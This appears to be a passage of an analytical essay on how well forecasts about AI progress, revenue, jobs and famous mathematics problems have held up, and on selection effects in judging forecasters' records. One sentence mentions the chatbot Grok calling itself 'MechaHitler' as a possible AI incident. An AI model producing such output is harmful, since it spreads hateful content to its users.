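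| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median benchmark forecasts did well for a year in which some scores doubled or tripled, but the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled.

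The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but that explains little of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, whereas it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the seven questions, 77% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration. For the revenue question, only 58% did.

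The survey also included yes/no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so these medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than people who expected such machines later, but the difference could easily be chance. The benchmark results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's timelines. Someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still think human-level machines are far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

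The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), usually shortened to LEAP, introduced a panel of 339 experts who answer regular rounds of questions, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of these forecasts with events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and the first two rows show Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most:

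| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
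| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Todd's forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 did better than most. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion, which covers more companies, may turn out too high.

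According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Part of Todd's own error came from thinking in percentage points. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so anyone who expects the next step to be another two points will forecast far too little progress.

Todd's title overstates the case a little. Sage's respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Months later, most of the LEAP forecasters expected less than 32% a year after that date. The panel's medians also don't show how widely its members disagreed. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030,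 well above the median.

### The forecasts about famous mathematics problems

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

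The event came 28 years before the researchers' median date, but how badly they did depends on the probability they gave to the first two years, which the median doesn't show. Todd did publish such a probability, 7% by the end of 2027, and its Brier score is 0.86.

The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, a forecast that scores 0.16. But they may have expected much the same as Todd. If the chance of a solution was constant from 2026 to 2040, 60% over fifteen years means about 6% a year, or 12% by the end of 2027. Most of the difference between a terrible score and a good one comes from the question's deadline.

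The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. A "yes" requires that the system operated independently and that the solution was published in a peer-reviewed journal. These resolution criteria can keep the question open for years after the problem has been solved.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw this progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Scoring forecasts against a single deadline can favour the forecaster with the less accurate view of what is coming. Aidan McLau's 60% forecast for 2025 failed, which gives it a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). A researcher who gave that year 1% would score almost zero. But McLau was off by less than a year, while the median researcher was off by decades.

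AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the results on 32 milestones with what AI scientists had predicted in a survey six years earlier, and judged the predictions "just right" overall.

### How fast reality is moving compared with AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, gives credit for being nearly on time. Each numerical prediction gets a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

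OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, after two months. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, which is about a third of the scenario's pace. Its revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

In February 2026 the group put the overall pace at about 65%, but that figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category gives 58–66%. The group prefers the category figures because it is mainly uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and wants to track abilities more directly. That reason is sensible, but weighting the categories differently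 would change the result.

Two of the individual grades are also debatable:

- For METR's time horizon, progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error.
- "Uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' own software research, came out far behind. The group had overestimated uplift at the start, before METR ran an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Uplift did grow during 2025, so the group thinks this grade is arguably too harsh.

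By mid-2026 the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure. Some of that increase may be because the group dropped its predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including one of its worst, a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The best actual score was 74.5%.

Unlike a hit rate, the pace multiplier distinguishes a prediction that comes true four months late from one that never comes true. Readers can also use it to correct the predictions that are still open. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding around January 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent within a year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so coding would be fully automated in December 2027. At 75%, it would be fully automated in August 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but in February the group expected the pace to slow as growth in computing power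 and staff slowed, which moved the date to mid-2028.

The method only works for things that move along a scale. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 the group put the real lead at zero to two months. That error can't be expressed as a multiplier, because the real race isn't a slower version of the one in the scenario. The scenario also has no AI incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023–2024, except ones that users deliberately prompt. The group lists Musk's chatbot, Grok, calling itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample.

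FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is by forecasters who contributed more conservative dates to the original project. The update lists striking resemblances between the story and events, such as a model that became a capable hacker as a by-product of learning to code, but says a story is hard to grade because nobody can count how many of its details were right. A long, detailed scenario gives readers many chances to find a match.

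The multiplier also doesn't measure calibration, since it doesn't use probabilities. The forecasters considered the scenario close to their most likely outcome, but their median dates were later. They expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario, so a pace of 75% doesn't show that they were overconfident.

### Records of hits and misses

The longest run of yearly predictions comes from the State of AI Report (2026). Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, its authors count 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Neither figure measures the authors' skill, because they deliberately predict unusual events, such as a particular acquisition falling through. Someone who predicted only that nothing unusual would happen would have a better hit rate.

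Scoring partial hits depends heavily on the authors' judgement. Of the ten predictions from 2025, they counted two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. The year's hit rate could be anything from 20% to 70%, depending on how much credit the partial hits get. The authors say most of their misses were errors of timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

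Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, made a set of predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are "no earlier than" a given year, some are "by" a given year, and a few are "not in my lifetime". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that they held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had thought them pessimistic.

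Some of his correct predictions went against strong expectations at the time. He said electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He also predicted that a generally recognised "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Language models filled that role within the period, although he says he had no idea it would be them.

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens early. It comes true even if the event is a century late or never happens. Brooks's "by" dates are riskier, and some have failed or look likely to. He predicted suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but neither company in the business will manage that. A fairer test of a "no earlier than" date is whether it was more accurate than the dates other people gave at the time. By that standard his driverless car predictions look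 good, because many in the industry expected fast progress.

Brooks's criteria have also needed interpretation. He predicted that no US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo now appears to offer one, but Brooks doesn't count it because remote staff can give the cars instructions and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing". He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) that he meant cars without human help, but a passenger alone in the back of a Waymo might well mark the prediction as a miss. He agreed, however, to count Waymo's cars as driverless when judging his prediction that 50 large US cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028, and he still expects to be right.

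In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. If "high confidence" means 90%, that is a Brier score of 0.057, which would be excellent on hard questions, but many of these were easy. For example, he predicted that AI models would go on making things up, that copyright lawsuits would continue and that power consumption would rise.

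Others contradicted prominent people. Marcus said, contrary to Musk, that there would be no AGI in 2025. He also said that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, which runs to 2027. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside assessment, also grades the prediction about the tasks as correct.

Marcus gave no total for his medium-confidence predictions. One was that valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion that year. He had made a similar error before, and admitted in the earlier review that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He has predicted the weaknesses of current systems better than how much money people will put into them. His dismissal of Schmidt suggests that he also underestimates how capable systems with those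 weaknesses can become.

Predictions about what AI won't do can be scored if they include a probability. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) listed ten things AI wouldn't do that year. It gave about 80% confidence that AI wouldn't play Pokémon or a similarly hard video game as well as a typical ten-year-old while using only generic supporting software. In June an AI model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The failed prediction has a Brier score of about 0.64.

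Elon Musk has a short and poor record of forecasting AGI. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025, and that forecast failed. During 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and if not, "next year for sure". He had moved the date by a year, described a more capable system and become more confident. If "probably" meant 60%, his first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. A forecaster who started at 60% could be sure of 2026 only by putting all of the remaining 40% on that year. If no system meets his definition by the end of December 2026, "for sure" will get a score of 1, the worst possible.

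Other company leaders have been closer. Todd suggests that anyone who expected their six-month promises to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code roughly fits this pattern if it refers to Anthropic's own code. Musk's forecast doesn't fit unless superintelligence is imminent.

### Jobs, growth and adoption

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have erred in the other direction, expecting too much too soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, a prediction the AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed. Marc Benioff of Salesforce expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, reports that coding agents were useful but had no equivalent in other kinds of work. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes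 failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was roughly right about the technology, if early, but wrong about hospitals. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gives two reasons it failed. Cheaper and faster readings led hospitals to order more scans, so they still needed the radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. He says about 100 AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval.

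The same two errors can affect any forecast that infers job losses directly from what AI can do. Unlike a capability forecast, a jobs forecast also depends on demand, the other tasks in the job, and how quickly organisations change, each of which usually adds delay.

Todd underestimated AI's abilities, but he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Hanania similarly writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly correct, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

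Revenue is a measure of adoption that doesn't fit this pattern, because it grew faster than almost everyone expected. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But revenue can far exceed forecasts without showing up in national statistics. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July would be about a third of 1% of US GDP, even if all of it came from American customers.

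The successful forecasts of little change are also less informative than they seem, because forecasters who expect faster change mostly agreed with them. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2030 and someone who expects it to take until 2060 would both have predicted an ordinary labour market in 2026. The success of these forecasts counts against Altman's and Benioff's predictions but doesn't help choose between 2030 and 2060.

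### Why many misses can amount to one

Forecasters who expected slower AI progress were wrong about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and the Millennium problem for the same reason. In early 2025, Todd explains, AI progress had recently sped up and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the fast and slow trends, so when the fast trend continued, they were repeatedly too low. Epoch AI also suggests that different benchmarks may partly measure a single underlying capability.

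Suppose scores on ten benchmarks will all pass some threshold if the fast trend continues, and none will if it stops. Forecaster A thinks the trend has a 70% chance of continuing, so A gives each score a 70% chance of passing. Forecaster B puts both chances at 30%. The trend continues, and all ten scores pass.

- Someone who treats the benchmarks as independent multiplies 70/30 by itself ten times, and concludes that the evidence favours A by about 4,800 to one.
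- In fact the ten results reveal only one thing, that the trend continued. The evidence favours A by 70 to 30, or 2.3 to one.

A's Brier score on the ten questions is 0.09 and B's is 0.49, the same as they would be on a single question. It is a mistake to treat the gap between them as if luck had ten chances to even out.

Real questions are less closely tied than this. When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, an average over N questions is about as reliable as one over

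> N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. With a correlation of 0.2, the same 20 questions are worth about four.

More than 100 people gave ranges for AI revenue in Sage's survey, but they were all forecasting the same number, so the 58% success rate doesn't come from 100 separate tests. The State of AI Report has only 69 forecasts, but they probably contain more independent evidence than a comparison of those totals suggests, because they cover eight years and topics as unrelated as chip mergers and drug discovery.

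The errors vary a little even within AI benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified scores rose more slowly than Sage's respondents and the AI Futures Project expected, while Cybench scores went far past the forecasts in the same year. But which forecasters look skilled in 2026 depends a good deal on whether they followed the fast trend. Todd switched to it at the end of 2025 and says the forecasts made since then have been more accurate. Anyone who did the same will keep looking accurate on dozens of questions while the trend lasts, but will be wrong on most of them at once if it breaks.

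## Selective exposure: which predictions are made, published and remembered

Todd, Marcus and Brooks have records that anyone can check, because they wrote their predictions down and later graded them. Most people who make predictions about AI do neither. Selective exposure occurs when people make, publish, remember or see only some predictions, so that the visible record is misleading.

Forecasters decide which questions to answer and which answers to publish. Other people repeat a few of the published predictions for years and forget the rest. Audiences then decide whom to listen to, often because of one prediction that came true. This filtering makes the record misleading even if everyone involved is honest and every forecast is good.

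Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses the example of a supermarket to show how selecting forecasts by their outcomes can make them look biased. The supermarket sells about 10,000 items. For each item, the forecast is exactly right about average daily sales, and actual sales vary around that average by chance. Suppose a manager looks up the items that sold nothing on a given day. All of those forecasts were too high, because they were above zero. The forecasts for the bestsellers were mostly too low. The manager might conclude that the forecaster is biased, but the apparent bias comes entirely from sorting the items by actual sales. Tichy recommends sorting them by forecast instead, so that the manager can check whether items forecast to sell five units sold about five on average.

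The usual calibration test for yes/no predictions about AI sorts them by forecast. Commentators tend to start instead from a striking event, such as AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and ask who predicted it.

### Which questions people answer

Average Brier scores depend heavily on which questions people answer. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects a score of 0.25 on questions with a 50% chance of "yes", but only 0.02 on questions with a 2% chance.

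Scores from Kalshi, a market where people trade real money on forecasts, show the same effect. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* reports a study by the company's own researchers, in which the markets scored 0.02 just before closing and around 0.09 three months earlier. Most of the uncertainty about an election or an interest-rate decision has gone by the day it happens. A company could truthfully advertise either figure as its accuracy.

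According to *An IRT forecasting model*, forecasters who choose their own questions are more likely to answer when they have expertise in the field or think the event is easy to predict, so their average Brier scores usually overstate their skill. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters answer more questions than bad ones, and that accounting for this can improve a statistical model's estimates of their ability. Those forecasters could choose how many questions to answer, so the finding may not hold for commentators, who sometimes make a lot of predictions because they have to write a weekly column.

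People who write forecasting questions can also select which predictions get made. In a forum discussion, *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, one participant suggested that a forecasting firm could build a reputation by asking questions that look harder than they are. "Will a leading AI company go bankrupt this year?" sounds difficult, but a firm that always answered 1% to such questions would usually get an excellent score.

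### How many correct predictions come from luck

Suppose 1,000 commentators each name the year in which an AI milestone will arrive, picking at random from the same 20 years. If it arrives in one of those years, about 50 of them will be right. All 50 can truthfully say they named the exact year, and a journalist looking for people who predicted it correctly will find only them.

Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 have insight and name the right year half the time. About five of them will be right, along with about 50 of the 990 who guess. Someone who was right therefore has about a 9% chance of being one of those 10, up from 1% beforehand. So a correct prediction is evidence of skill, but the person who made it is still probably a guesser.

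If the commentators then do the same for an unrelated milestone, about 2.5 experts and 2.5 guessers will be right both times. If only five of the 1,000 were experts, guessers would still outnumber experts two to one after two correct predictions. In an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the management researcher Jerker Denrell (2013) takes the more pessimistic view that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke.

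### Why a correct extreme forecast can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that, unlike in these examples, correctly predicting an extreme event can make it less likely that the forecaster is good. According to NYU Stern's summary of their model, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, extreme outcomes are so rare that people who consider all the available information seldom predict them. People who rely on intuition or overreact to a single sign predict them often, and so make many of the correct predictions.

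Here is an invented example with 100 periods, five of which bring an extreme event:

| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts an extreme event | 1 time | 30 times |
| Correct extreme predictions | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 26 |
| Extreme events missed | 4 | 1 |
| Right overall | 96 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

A reader who looks only at the five extreme events will see that the overreacting forecaster predicted four and the careful one predicted one. If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicted a particular extreme event is four times as likely to be the overreacting type as the careful type. Sorting by forecast, as Tichy recommends, makes the careful forecaster look better. The careful forecaster's one warning came true, compared with 13% of the overreacting forecaster's warnings.

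However, the harm from each type of error matters as well as overall accuracy. If missing an extreme event does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm, acting on the overreacting forecaster's warnings leads to less total harm, despite the 26 false alarms.

Denrell and Fang tested their argument on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. They took predictions by about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction (Keohane 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The one with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record. According to Denrell, this person's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

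Another of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, visited a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005 when others were lowering theirs. He came first that year, after finishing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rankings. Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, in which the people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors.

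The survey data are limited. A post on the website Daily Speculations objected that three years is a short period and that its author had never seen the measure of success before. The threshold for an "extreme" forecast is also low. If economists expected 2% inflation on average, a forecast of 2.4% would count. The data show that people who often depart from the consensus have worse records, but applying this to financial crashes or the arrival of AGI relies on the model.

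Keohane's main example is the economist Nouriel Roubini, who warned the International Monetary Fund in 2006 of a housing bust and a deep recession, and became famous when both happened. He later predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year just under $80. He also expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. Both predictions were badly wrong, but Keohane picked them to make a point and doesn't give Roubini's full record, so the article is selective too.

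### Whether this applies to people who foresaw fast AI progress

Some forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost everyone else and were right. Whether Denrell and Fang's result counts against them depends on why they disagreed with the consensus.

Denrell thinks success is a poor sign of ability in fields where chance has a large effect, such as trading or founding companies. It is a much better sign in a sprint, where nobody can qualify without skill. Forecasting AI benchmarks falls in between. Scores have followed fairly steady trends for long periods, so a forecaster could get them right by extending a published graph. But it was uncertain that the trend would continue, and a forecaster who was right about this on ten benchmarks may have made only one correct call.

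The table above suggests that counting false alarms is a better test. Someone who has announced every year since 2005 that AGI is five years away has more than a dozen false alarms, and deserves little credit for being right about benchmark scores in 2025. A forecaster who expected slower progress until the evidence changed has far fewer.

Questions on which the answer predicting rapid change was wrong, such as those about SWE-bench Verified scores and jobs in 2025, also help distinguish accurate forecasters from people who simply exaggerate. Todd expected faster technical progress than most forecasters but little effect on employment by now, and was right about both. Someone who simply exaggerates would have been wrong about employment. Musk's AGI forecasts look more like overreaction than Todd's do.

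There is little direct evidence of Denrell and Fang's pattern among AI forecasters. In Sage's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made slightly worse benchmark forecasts, but the difference could easily be chance, and the survey covers only one year.

### Fame and accuracy

The best-known evidence about famous forecasters comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic experts, which ran for about 20 years. It covered 82,361 predictions by 284 people, according to Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong*. Tetlock found that accuracy was unrelated to having a doctorate, policy experience, access to classified information or particular political views, but that the more attention the media gave to experts, the less accurate they were.

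In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock singles out the experts who predicted booms and those who predicted disasters. The boom predictors gave a 65% probability to hopeful scenarios that happened only 15% of the time, and the disaster predictors gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time. If every forecast had been exactly 65% in the first group and 70% in the second, their Brier scores would be 0.38 and 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

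Tetlock attributes the link with fame to styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" explain events through one big theory, which they argue confidently, while "foxes" draw on several ideas and qualify what they say. Foxes make fewer mistakes, but a television producer who wants viewers may well prefer a hedgehog. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the most spectacular correct predictions of the past 50 years, although their overall record is worse. Denrell and Fang found the same pattern among economists.

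Experts who think in a balanced way tend to stay out of the limelight, but the relationship is fairly weak. Tetlock (2006) reports a correlation of 0.28 in *Expert political judgment*, so thinking style accounts for about 8% of the variation in media attention, and plenty of balanced thinkers are famous. The cause is also uncertain, since journalists may seek out overconfident people or be sought out by them.

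News coverage adds to the effect after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines about forecasters, including "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so" from after the 2008 financial crisis. An expert who had put the chance of a crisis at 10% would not have made a good headline, even though that may have been the best estimate available.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Critics also select predictions. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should not give Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other well-informed people. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel's evidence was a list of earlier claims that he considered dramatic and overconfident:

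- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology "no later than 2010", and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass human abilities between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to build an AI that would rapidly improve itself. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

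Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would surely give a better impression. He also gave a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. A reader replying to *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* asked why anyone would post a sample they knew to be misleading. Others objected that Yudkowsky had publicly disowned what he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and that a critic could make a similar list for any prominent thinker. One argued that people with cleaner records have mostly never made a big claim, and that a mixed record comes with working on new ideas.

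Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he chose the examples. They were the ones that came to mind after reading many old documents, and he labelled them as cherry-picked because he didn't want to spend the time on a full review. He maintained that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. This distinction is a good answer to the argument about new ideas, because readers were using Yudkowsky's probability itself as a reason for alarm.

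But the list can't show how reliable the probabilities are, because three failures would be a dreadful record out of four predictions and could be a very good one out of forty. Failures are more informative when the forecaster was almost certain, since predictions correctly given a 99% chance should fail only about three times in 300. That test is hard to apply here because the 2001 forecast gave a 15-year range and used the word "probably", which could mean anything from 55% to 90%.

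Critics also complain that Yudkowsky has no track record to grade. When forecasters on Metaculus moved their AGI date earlier, he said they had moved toward his view. Critics replied that he could have posted his own forecasts there and hadn't. A defender answered that Yudkowsky had only said that one estimate was wrong, which doesn't require being a better forecaster in general, but conceded that without a full set of probabilities from him, the episode was only weak evidence in his favour.

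Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the argument because Yudkowsky had criticised his way of forecasting. Christiano said that anyone who claims a method doesn't work must say what works better and be willing to compare the two on actual predictions. He recalled saying in discussions inside OpenAI that there was at least a 25% chance language models would improve as much as they later did just from being made larger. He acknowledged that this shouldn't persuade anyone else, because he hadn't published the forecast.

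The two men did have one bet, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano wrote beforehand that a win for Yudkowsky would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, and a loss would be an eighth of a bit against him. These figures match a probability of AI winning gold of about 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for Christiano. AI did reach the gold standard in 2025, which by Christiano's measure was one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky.

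The AI Forecast Ledger records the bet as a hit for Yudkowsky, under the claim that AI would win gold by 2025. He gave that a 16% chance, so he thought it probably wouldn't happen. He deserves credit for giving it twice the probability that Christiano did, but a ledger of hits and misses can't show that.

### Collections of failed predictions

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, marks each entry as either "Closed (falsified)" or "Open". It has no status for predictions that come true. All of its predictions from 1958 to 2017 are that AI will reach some level of ability or replace some kind of work. Someone who read only those entries would not learn that most forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in 2025 and 2026.

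A website that collects failed predictions would have plenty of entries even if every forecaster were perfectly calibrated. If 100 such forecasters each made ten predictions at 70% confidence, about 300 of the 1,000 predictions would fail. One such site includes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. If that means 55%, the failure counts only slightly against him.

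Some of the archive's entries were never dated predictions. Mark Zuckerberg described "one of our goals for the next five to ten years", which is a target. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future", and the archive gives his statement a deadline of 2021. It gives the same deadline to a 1996 passage by Yudkowsky whose quoted text contains no date.

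The archive includes some failed predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such examples show that eminent people can be badly wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

The AI Forecast Ledger includes predictions that came true, and two AI models check its verdicts independently. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions and counted one as a hit. But it describes its entries as the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and Tetlock's findings suggest that the loudest forecasters are less accurate than average. The 20% hit rate is therefore a poor guide to how accurate AI forecasters are in general.

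### How to correct for selection

The simplest correction is for an organiser to choose the questions and have everyone answer all of them. Forecasters then can't improve their scores by picking easy questions. The organiser could still raise scores that way, so it helps if someone with no stake in the results writes the questions.

People usually skip some questions even so, and the organiser needs a rule for the gaps. Suppose a set contains 20 questions with a 2% chance of "yes" and 20 with a 50% chance. Anna answers only the easy ones and Ben only the hard ones, and both give exactly the right probabilities. Their expected Brier scores depend on the rule:

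| Treatment of skipped questions | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Count them as forecasts of 50% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Fill in the other forecasters' median | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Here the other forecasters' medians are also 2% and 50%, so the last rule correctly shows that Anna and Ben are equally good. It works well even if the medians are somewhat wrong. With a median of 10% on the easy questions, Ben's score would be 0.14.

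When no common set exists, a grader can compare two people on the questions both answered, but there may be very few. A comparison of Yudkowsky and Christiano, who have argued about AI for years, would rest largely on their Olympiad bet. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, use a method that can also compare people whose questions only partly overlap. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each forecaster together, much as examiners do when candidates take different exams. The method needs enough shared questions to link the forecasters. Tournaments provide these, but essays and interviews rarely do.

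Registering predictions in advance, as the State of AI Report does, deals with selective publication and memory, but only if the register includes every prediction. Otherwise, a forecaster could seal 20 envelopes, each naming a different year, and later open only the right one. The register therefore has to show how many predictions each person has made and list any they never return to as ungraded.

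Some experts decline to give dates, so there are no dated predictions from them to register or grade.

### AI systems that score the pundits

Checking thousands of old columns by hand takes too long for most readers, but AI may make it quick. After matching superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in Metaculus' seasonal tournament on 5 September, the first time an AI had won, according to the Hindustan Times. The forecasting startup Preseen is trying to score news pundits' track records so that its AI can decide which pundits to use in its forecasts.

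Such a system could count the false alarms that audiences forget, which would help correct for selection after publication. It couldn't count predictions that a pundit never published. It would also have to turn phrases such as "could well happen" into probabilities, and the probability chosen for each phrase would affect the score. A pundit who knew about the scoring might respond with more careful probabilities, as Tetlock hopes, or with vaguer language that is harder to score.

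Selection can also inflate the scores of AI forecasters. A developer can test a forecaster on past questions, giving it only the information available at the time, then change its instructions and try again. If the developer tests 50 versions on the same questions and publishes the best score, some of that score will be luck. A fair test uses new questions that none of the versions has been tested on.

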